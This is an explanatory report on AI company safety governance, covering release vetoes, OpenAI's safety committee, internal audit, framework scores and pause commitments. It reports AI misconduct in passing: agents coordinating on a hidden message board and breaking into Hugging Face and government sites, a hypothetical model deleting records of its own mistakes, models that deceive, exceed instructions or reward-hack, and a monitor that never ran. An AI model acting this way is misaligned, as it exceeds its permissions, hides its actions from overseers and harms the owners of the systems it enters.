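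It would be fairly easy to check whether the company has kept its promise. The software that schedules jobs already records which team used which chips and for how long. Internal audit could compare these records with the promise and report to the board every quarter on the compute delivered, the requests refused, the length of delays and the number of staff. A company might not want rivals to know its total compute, but it could publish the percentages and show the full figures to an outside assessor. If OpenAI had done this in 2023, the public could have learned of the Superalignment team's shortage from the first or second quarterly report, while Leike and the team were still there to use the chips.

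## Who can block a release

A safety team with plenty of computing power can find a serious fault in a model and still have no say in whether the company releases it. To block the release, someone has to report the fault to a person who is both able and willing to stop it.

### How a finding gets lost

Suppose a tester gives a new model 400 long jobs, and in six of them it deletes records of its own mistakes. Her team leader thinks confusing instructions caused four of these, so he reports only the other two. The head of safety, who has a dozen other results to summarise, writes that the fault is rare and that a monitor should catch most cases. The chief executive reads one page recommending release with monitoring, and the directors see a slide that lists no reason to delay.

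Each person shortened the account for a busier reader and made a defensible judgement, and nobody lied. But if customers run a million such jobs a day, the tester's rate implies 15,000 deleted records a day and the team leader's implies 5,000, and the directors heard neither figure.

A finding can also arrive too late. Repeating the test may take five days, and a committee that meets weekly may not see the result for another week. If the launch is ten days away, the date may come before anyone has decided. A company that requires a signature before release would then hold the model, while a company that requires an objection to stop a release would let it go out.

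Finally, a manager can read the whole finding and release the model anyway. This failure is the easiest to trace afterwards, as long as the company makes the manager put the reasons in writing.

In the months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, warnings seem not to have got past the lower levels of the company. The campaign coalition Not For Private Gain (2026), a critic of OpenAI's restructuring, compiled the dates, largely from OpenAI's disclosures. In May a team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but it did not grasp what this meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a particular test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took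 a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

Nobody has reported that an executive overruled the staff. The people closest to the tests judged the warning signs too minor to stop for, so a director with the power to halt the work may never have heard about them. A company can guard against this by listing events that staff must report to directors even if they seem minor, such as any unauthorised access to the internet, and by attaching the tester's own summary to each report. The list has to be short, because directors who receive dozens of false alarms a month will stop reading them.

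### Three places to put the safety function

The head of safety can advise the head of product, report separately to the chief executive, or report directly to the board.

Advising the head of product is quickest. She knows the model, controls the engineers who can repair it, and may fix in an afternoon a fault that a committee would discuss for a month. But she can also reject the advice without anyone above her learning that she received it. This approach suits small faults that she has her own reasons to fix.

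If the head of safety reports directly to the chief executive, the heads of safety and product have equal rank, and the chief executive can hear both sides of a disagreement. The chief executive also knows what a delay would cost, but sets the pay of both heads and has probably promised the revenue that the launch would bring. NASA's Michael Griffin faced the same conflict over a shuttle launch in 2006.

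If the head of safety can go directly to the board, the chief executive cannot keep a dispute from the directors. However, the directors work part-time and know less about the model than anyone who has argued about it so far. She also has to keep working with the chief executive after going over his head, so she may save this right for a catastrophe and never use it. Private meetings with the directors every quarter and before each major launch would let her raise a doubt without first declaring a crisis.

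A company can use all three, with engineers settling most problems directly and the formal lines carrying the disputes that remain.

### The process at three companies

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from different departments, makes the first judgement. Its members read one report on what a model can do and another on its planned safeguards. OpenAI said when it introduced this version that the group can recommend release, further testing or stronger protection. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

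*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes one clause that lets leadership decide without the advisory group's participation and another that makes leadership "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". The advisory group can therefore influence decisions but not veto them, and the people it advises also run the business. The board can reverse a decision afterwards.

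On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet new laws in California and the European Union. It refers readers to the older document for details of who decides on a release. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the new framework, but Not For Private Gain points out that only the older document makes the advisory group responsible for judging dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The older document also predates OpenAI's restructuring, so it omits the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI promised in August 2026 to update it.

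Anthropic's framework creates a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving training and release decisions and making sure safety work has enough resources. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, staff sent their reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to this officer and the chief executive, "who will make the ultimate determination". Before releasing the model, the company had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but this procedure did not require the trust's approval.

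Anthropic did not say in that clause what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. The officer has a veto if both must agree, but is only an adviser if the chief executive's view prevails. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3, which also dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally.

Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about who reviews a dangerous model. Version 2.0 named three bodies that might do so, including the company's AGI Safety Council. Version 3.0 replaced the names with an "appropriate governance function". The same people may still do the reviews, but an outsider could not tell whether they had reviewed a particular model or who had overruled them.

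### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, two weeks after the leaders of the Superalignment team left. According to OpenAI (2024), directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman would lead it, and it would make recommendations to the full board. IT Brew reported in *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* that the other members included the chief scientist and the heads of several safety and security teams. Altman therefore helped advise the board on decisions that he and his staff had made.

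That September OpenAI turned it into an "independent Board oversight committee". Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. Engadget noted that Altman was no longer a member. Managers would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee, together with the full board, could delay a launch until its concerns were resolved.

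The 2025 restructuring agreements made the committee part of the non-profit and let it halt a release or require safeguards short of that. Kolter can observe the company's board meetings. He told the Associated Press that the committee's work covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from help with weapons to chatbots that harm people's mental health (Fortune, 2025).

The agreements also included a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right is stronger than a power to halt, because the company cannot act until it has approval. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell how far the right extends.

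The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", that many other launches had slipped because it asked for more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback. The delays over data suggest that OpenAI does wait for the committee.

But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, when, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

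Accounts of later delays in 2026 attribute them to the company rather than the committee. In August OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model, as its own framework required, because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 28 September it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). It had scored poorly on alignment tests, where it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions.

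Scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra was a harder test of the safety staff's influence than a pause early in training, because OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. The safety staff prevailed, but at a time when caution had unusual support. OpenAI had paused its most advanced training the week before, after its agents entered government websites without permission, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

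The committee may have pressed for these delays in private, or the executives may have acted before the committee had to. Its role in releases that went ahead is also unclear. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September while disclosing that the model was "less monitorable" than its predecessors. Six days later, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman asking when the committee had learned of the summer's break-ins and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

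The committee probably also lacks staff. Its members are part-time directors, although they now include Paul Christiano. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on the non-profit's oversight of the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization". If the committee has no analysts of its own, it must judge a model largely from papers written by the people who want to release it.

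The power to block a release may also come too late. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a veto over releases would not have stopped them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a technical team monitor how a company uses its unreleased models and that a separate board supervise decisions about that use. OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a "safety and security" decision, so it is unclear whether its committee could stop an internal test.

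### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large firms often divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. In an AI company, the first line would be the engineers and product managers who build and launch models, and so take the risks. The second would be safety staff who set standards, question the first line and can escalate disputes. The third would be internal auditors, who check the work of both and report to the board.

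Suppose the rules require a monitor on every test of a model's hacking ability. Engineers switch it on, safety staff make sure it catches bad behaviour, and auditors later check whether it was running on twenty randomly chosen tests. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Such an audit could have found the gap before the incident.

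The first and second lines are hard to tell apart when one person has two jobs. Stelling and colleagues could not tell which line Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belonged to, because the officer both approves decisions and oversees the policy. OpenAI's decision to place safety under a research leader raises a similar doubt. Combining roles in this way may help information flow, but it makes the third line more important because the second is partly checking its own work.

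Internal auditors have worked in companies since the 1930s, mostly on accounts, security and compliance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how internal auditors could examine AI safety. A chief audit executive would propose a plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board would approve it.

Auditors could examine the models themselves, the systems around them or how people make decisions. Checking whether a test measures a dangerous ability gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date quickly. Audits of access controls, logs and incident response cost less and stay valid for longer. The cheapest audits cover the procedures for release approvals, reports to senior managers and overrides, which change slowly. For example, an auditor could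 compare thirty findings from the testers' records with what the directors read about each one, to find where the six deletions in 400 jobs became a slide that reported no reason to delay.

The auditors could be employees, outside contractors or both. Employees know the company and keep its secrets in-house, but their careers depend on it. An outside firm looks more independent, though it also wants to keep its client. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with an employed chief audit executive who brings in specialists for particular jobs.

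An annual audit would be too slow for some of this work. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so three launches could pass through a faulty approval process before anyone checked it. They recommend reviewing different subjects at different frequencies. A company might review its decision rules every year and its security controls every quarter, investigate incidents immediately, and use software to check continuously that monitors are running.

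Secrecy is harder to arrange, because every extra person who sees sensitive material makes a leak more likely. Auditors can confirm from policies and organisation charts that a committee exists, but to know whether it was told the truth they need test results, logs, interviews and sometimes code. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors tiered, time-limited access and using "clean rooms", which are secure environments for examining the most sensitive material.

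Internal auditors usually report a failed control to the board and let it decide what to do, rather than blocking a release themselves. They can also focus too much on procedure, certifying that five people attended a meeting without asking whether those people understood the evidence. In a company whose founders control most of the votes, an auditor may find it hard to criticise a founder. Still, managers have a reason to write more careful summaries if they know an auditor will later compare them with the original results.

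### What twelve companies have put in writing

Stelling and colleagues at the safety organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Identifying risk, analysing it, treating it and governance each counted for a quarter of the score. A company got 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent if it met the highest standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earned less than a commitment such as "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all of it.

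Overall scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18. The table gives the results for governance and three of its parts.

| Company | Governance overall | Board risk committee | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 10% or less | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 25% | 50% |
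| NVIDIA | 23% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 21% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 18% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| Magic | 10% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 7% | 10% or less | 25% | 0% |

OpenAI has a board committee for safety but no executive risk officer, while Anthropic has a risk officer but no such committee. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on a separate criterion for oversight from outside the board, because of its trust. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and even Microsoft, the highest scorer, did not make clear whether its auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff followed procedure.

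A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75 per cent for governance, against a median of 20, but only 39 per cent for analysing risk. Companies already know how to set up a risk committee or hire an auditor, but may not yet know how to measure some dangers from AI.

The scores are based on documents, so they can understate or overstate how well a company's practices work. A company with strong private procedures and a short framework scores badly. Gomez and colleagues call internal audit standard at listed companies, so a zero for Meta, Amazon or NVIDIA, which are all listed, probably means that the company's framework doesn't mention auditors, not that it employs none. Companies also earn points for promises they later break. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document, although it had committed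 to share its test results.

A high score is also weak evidence of quality. The study gave OpenAI 90 per cent for its board committee based on the committee's written powers, whether or not anyone told its members about the agents' message board. The scores also depend partly on the researchers' judgement, and SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write the framework that came second for governance. The study is most useful for showing what a company has not promised, since outsiders cannot hold a company to a rule it never wrote down.

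### The officer who can say no

An officer with the authority to block a launch may be afraid to use it. Suppose she holds $20 million of the company's shares and expects a delay to lower their price by 5 per cent. Blocking the launch would cost her $1 million, perhaps more than her annual salary. If the chief executive also sets her bonus and can dismiss her, she has three personal reasons to judge the evidence against launching inconclusive.

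The simplest remedy is to pay the person who can block a release a good fixed salary, set by independent directors, with no bonus linked to launches or revenue. If the company must pay her partly in shares, it could bar her from selling them until several years after she leaves, so that a brief fall in the price matters less to her. It should not pay her for blocking launches either, since she would then find reasons to block harmless ones. The directors could instead judge her work by comparing her forecasts with the faults that appear after release. That would work for common faults but would reveal little about how well she predicts rare disasters.

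Banks have faced the same problem with their chief risk officers. In 2015 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommended that the board or its risk committee approve the officer's appointment and dismissal, and that the bank announce a removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Under this arrangement a chief executive can still get rid of a difficult officer, but can't do it quietly. At OpenAI the Safety and Security Committee could approve comparable appointments and dismissals, and at Anthropic the directors elected by the trust could.

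In October 2024, Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. This protects the role in a different way, because a co-founder is hard to dismiss and colleagues will listen to him. But he also owns a large block of shares, and as chief science officer he helps direct the research whose results he must judge. An outsider would have fewer conflicts of interest but probably less influence, at least in the first year.

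Complete job security for officers who can block a release would be a mistake, because some will be bad at the work. A reasonable compromise would be a fixed term of perhaps five years, during which the company could dismiss an officer for misconduct or poor judgement but not for an expensive decision. The officer's staff and access to information need the same protection, because a company could effectively remove her by moving her best testers elsewhere.

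The person who can block a release need not have the final say. An absolute veto lets one person stop the company by mistake, and it encourages the chief executive to appoint someone who will never use it. The chief executive could instead have the right to overrule an objection, but only by sending the directors his reasons and the original finding at least three working days before launch. The person with the power to block would then object more readily, since an objection would prompt further discussion rather than settle the matter, and the directors would have time to call the tester.

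## Promises to pause and the effect of rivals

An executive who has to rule on an objection three days before a launch is under pressure, because customers are waiting and a rival may be about to release something similar. A company can instead state in writing, months earlier, when it will stop training or withhold a model. This promise insulates safety work much as a reserved budget does, by taking a choice away from people who will later be under pressure. Its weakness is time inconsistency, since the company can usually withdraw the promise once keeping it becomes expensive.

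### What makes a promise bind

The trigger for a pause has to be clear enough that people who want to launch cannot argue it away. A company that promises to stop "if a model becomes too dangerous" still has to decide at the time what counts as too dangerous. It would have much less to decide if it promised to stop when a model breaks into four of ten specified test networks, although staff could still dispute whether a particular test was fair.

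Someone outside the company should decide whether a model has met the trigger for a pause. The staff who run a test choose how long the model gets and which tools it may use. A model that breaks into three networks in two hours might break into six in two days, so a company that doesn't want to pause can get the result it wants by keeping the test short, without falsifying anything.

Breaking the promise also has to cost more than keeping it. In the earlier release example, the company would break its promise unless doing so cost more than $0.4 billion. Lost trust and resignations might cost the company that much, but nobody can know beforehand. To remove the doubt, a company could deposit $0.5 billion with an independent trustee, who would give the money away if the company broke its promise.

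A promise to pause can also be too rigid. Whoever writes the trigger has to guess what models and tests will look like in three years, and may guess wrong. The company therefore needs a way to correct bad rules, but it could require a year's notice before any change takes effect. Managers could then fix a rule that no longer made sense, but couldn't drop one to save this quarter's launch.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

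Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set out the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised that if its models became more capable faster than it could build the safeguards, it would pause training until it caught up.

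Anthropic's own executives judged whether a model had reached a new level, and the main penalty for breaking the promise was a damaged reputation. The company could also rewrite the policy. The employee who led the 2026 rewrite noted in the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The essay concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He ordered them to ignore him if he begged to be untied, but nobody at Anthropic had orders to refuse if the company's leaders wanted to drop a commitment.

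In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3, which no longer commits it to pause unilaterally. It dropped that commitment mainly because of competition. According to a Fudan University report that June, Anthropic apparently argued that a laboratory that halts while its competitors advance falls behind without achieving its wider safety aims. The employee who led the rewrite also supported it because some of the old requirements had been "distorting our safety efforts" and because the new version added a roadmap, risk reports and a move towards outside review. This employee had been pushing for the change for about a year, so it was probably not a sudden reaction to the commercial pressure that Dario Amodei described in February.

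Withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than breaking it quietly, and a promise nobody expects a company to keep is worth little. But the timing was awkward, because Anthropic dropped its promise shortly before keeping it might have become expensive. Two months later, the company disclosed that Claude Mythos, a then-unreleased model, had learned on its own to find security holes in common software and break in through them.

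Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but still says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The decision to stop now depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which outsiders cannot observe.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, so nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself. He points out that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) disputes the claim that a halt is undesirable. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and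 then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic completed what Ortutay describes as the largest initial public offering on record. Investors, at least, do not seem to have penalized the company much for the change.

### Exceptions for rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework saying it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

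In Fortune's (2025) starker account, OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, though OpenAI had previously promised to release nothing above "medium risk". Experts disagreed about the new framework, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

The exception is reasonable because if anyone can already use one company's model to plan an attack, a second model with the same ability adds less danger than the first did. But the least careful developer can then lower the standard for everyone. Suppose four companies have safeguards that score 10, and a fifth releases a model whose safeguards score 3. Each of the four could drop to 4 and still describe itself as more protective than its rival. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, since four additional weakly protected models would add a good deal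 of danger, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition. A critic argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it settles so little about the level of assurance.

Google DeepMind's exception is broader. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2025, the company said some safeguards do society much less good if only one developer adopts them. It called them recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to announce an adjustment or to remain more careful than the least careful company.

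### A game with two companies

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the problem behind these exceptions a prisoner's dilemma, a term from game theory. Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to pause training for six months. The invented scores below show how much each company's leaders value each outcome, counting money, safety and anything else they care about.

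| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A scores 3, B scores 3 | A scores 0, B scores 4 |
| A continues | A scores 4, B scores 0 | A scores 1, B scores 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

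Now suppose trustees without a financial stake control A, and no investor can influence them. They may still score a lone pause at 0, because they expect B to build the most powerful systems first and to take less care over them. Protecting A from investors doesn't change what B does. It might help a little if a lone pause scored low partly because it would lower A's share price. But if ignoring the share price raises the score from 0 to 0.5, A will still continue, because continuing scores 1.

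Insulation may do more to help companies keep an agreement to pause. Much of the attraction of continuing while a rival pauses is the chance to take its customers. If both companies' leaders cared less about revenue, they might value continuing alone at 2 instead of 4. Neither company would then gain by cheating while the other paused, since they value pausing together at 3. Each would still continue if it expected the other to continue, so the companies would need to trust each other.

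A lone company's restraint may also be worth more than the table suggests if others copy it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei asking people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but worries that applicants may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to behave better. Rivals are also more likely to copy an easy practice, such as publishing a test result, than a six-month pause.

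### Promises that depend on a rival

Company A can change B's choice by promising to pause if an inspector confirms that B has paused, and to continue otherwise. B can then no longer get 4 by continuing while A pauses. It must choose between a joint pause worth 3 and a joint race worth 1, so it pauses. A risks little by making the offer, because if B refuses, both companies continue as they would have anyway. B needs the same assurance about A, because A could otherwise wait for B to pause and then continue.

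Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheat. Suppose they catch secret training with probability *p*, after which the honest company resumes work and both companies score 1. A cheat's expected score is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4 = 4 − 3*p*. An honest company scores 3, so cheating is the worse choice if the inspectors catch more than one cheat in three. If winning the race scored 10 instead of 4, they would have to catch more than seven in nine. This is a serious difficulty for AI, because anyone who expects the first self-improving system to give its owner a lasting lead will value winning very highly.

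Inspectors also have to find cheating quickly. If they discover it only after five of the six months, the cheat scores 4 for those five months and 1 for the last. The average is 3.5, so the cheat still gains even though the inspectors always find the cheating eventually.

The companies would first have to agree on what a pause covers. Developers start with pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. A company could stop pretraining but move all its chips to reinforcement learning, or stop both while its researchers prepare a better model for when training resumes. Inspectors would need records of how the company used all its chips, including rented ones, and a way to find undeclared machines. They should work for a third party, since neither company would show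 its methods to the other.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls giving outside evaluators employee-like access "the key step" for verifying any such commitment. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, but common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would require other companies and governments to join. Amodei added that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to slow their work. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

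Amodei compared the evaluators with supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. In the game, inspectors can be effective without fines, because the honest company punishes a company that cheats by resuming work. But that punishment restarts the race, and it fails if the cheating company already has a decisive lead.

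When a pause depends on more than two companies, one refusal can spoil the agreement. Anthropic's conditions for a pause, set out in June 2026, were that the leading laboratories take part and can credibly show that they have slowed down. It offered treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told reporters, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down" (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). A company gives up nothing by making a conditional promise if nobody can meet the conditions, so the best test of its sincerity is whether it helps build the means of verification.

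*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal published by the think tank GovAI, ties pausing to tests for dangerous abilities. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses some of its work and tells the other developers, who pause related work too. They all resume only after studying the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. The company that finds a problem would benefit from not having to stop alone. However, every company would have an interest in keeping the tests easy, since a failure by any company's model would interrupt its own work. In the mildest version, only public pressure would hold developers to the scheme.

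### The staff petition

In July 2026, employees of the leading companies asked for the means to make such an agreement work. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to slow automated AI development across the industry because, they said, every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories wanted to prepare for later coordination and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

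Amodei signed the petition, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it within hours. OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Altman. An executive can sign such a petition without giving anything up, because it asks the government to act. But more than a thousand people who work on the technology publicly agreed that their employers could not be expected to stop on their own, which is strong evidence that the game describes a real problem.

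Progress since then has been slow. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by developers alongside government measures to change their incentives, and said concrete proposals on pacing would follow soon. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had presented employees with three ideas under discussion in the industry, and predicted that getting every developer to agree would be difficult. On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which offered what the company called a starting point for shared safety standards. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that it might be better to start with US regulation than to wait for an international agreement.

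### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless stopped some work that summer without waiting for an agreement. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while staff used smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment. OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's framework.

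At that threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Fortune (2026) described this as a commitment to pause until the safeguards were ready. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the threshold. It then required extra monitoring whenever the model used tools, and a significant number of projects stayed paused until they could meet stricter security rules. This is the clearest case so far of a written trigger affecting what a company did, although the Hugging Face attack would probably have led to some of the same measures.

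The case also shows how much control a company keeps over its own promise. OpenAI judged whether Astra had met the trigger, decided which work could resume and released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks later. It was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, just as its models approached the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new rules may well be stricter, since OpenAI wants them to cover training as well as release, but limits do not bind a company tightly if it can revise them when it reaches them.

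Anthropic at first suggested that it did not need a similar pause. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning for several weeks. The pause covered higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks), and most of the work had since resumed. The pause followed incidents made public on 30 July and 4 August, so it was probably still under way, or had only just ended, when Anthropic described its safeguards as sufficient.

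Anthropic also described two interruptions from before the summer's incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of reward hacking, or earning rewards without doing the intended task. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. No rival had agreed to stop at the same time. But these repairs probably made the models better products as well as safer ones, so they aren't evidence that a company would accept a lasting disadvantage.

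MTS's *OpenAI Paces the Frontier* calls OpenAI's pause "a strong data point" against the prediction that AI companies would never slow down unless forced to. That is fair for a two-week pause, though OpenAI and Anthropic both acted after embarrassing incidents and while preparing to go public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without losing customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

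### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's stock-market filing in October gave investors little reason to expect the company to slow down alone. Mowshowitz read it as saying that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but considered the rest of its pacing plan useless unless the whole industry joined. Anthropic described AI that helps to build better AI as the core of its business plan, and warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to develop such AI. Mowshowitz also thought the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

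Investors who bought shares on that basis could reasonably be surprised by a long pause. Anthropic's directors could respond that the company states on the cover of the same filing that it is a public benefit corporation. The filing therefore permits Anthropic to pause alone, even if that is costly, but gives no one grounds to expect it.

### The six-week delay

Five weeks after that filing, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had, on its own, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by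 January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Investors did not seem to mind. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that the shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading, a week after dipping below their offer price. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates whom the company once counted as its closest allies, so some shareholders may have hoped the pause would repair its reputation. Others may have expected the delay to cost little. One morning's trading can't settle the matter, but it doesn't support the fear that shareholders would punish even a short delay.

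Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland, who presents this estimate, says it is probably slightly too low. The effect is so small largely because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Both judgements could be right, since a company can lose valuable time against its rivals while the industry hardly slows down.

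Lifland was more hopeful about another measure Anthropic is trying, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop the next. If the wait stayed in place throughout the rapid progress he expects, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The legal minimum Amodei proposes, 60 to 90 days, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These are median forecasts with very wide ranges. They also measure only delay, and six weeks of better security could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day, for example by preventing the theft of a model.

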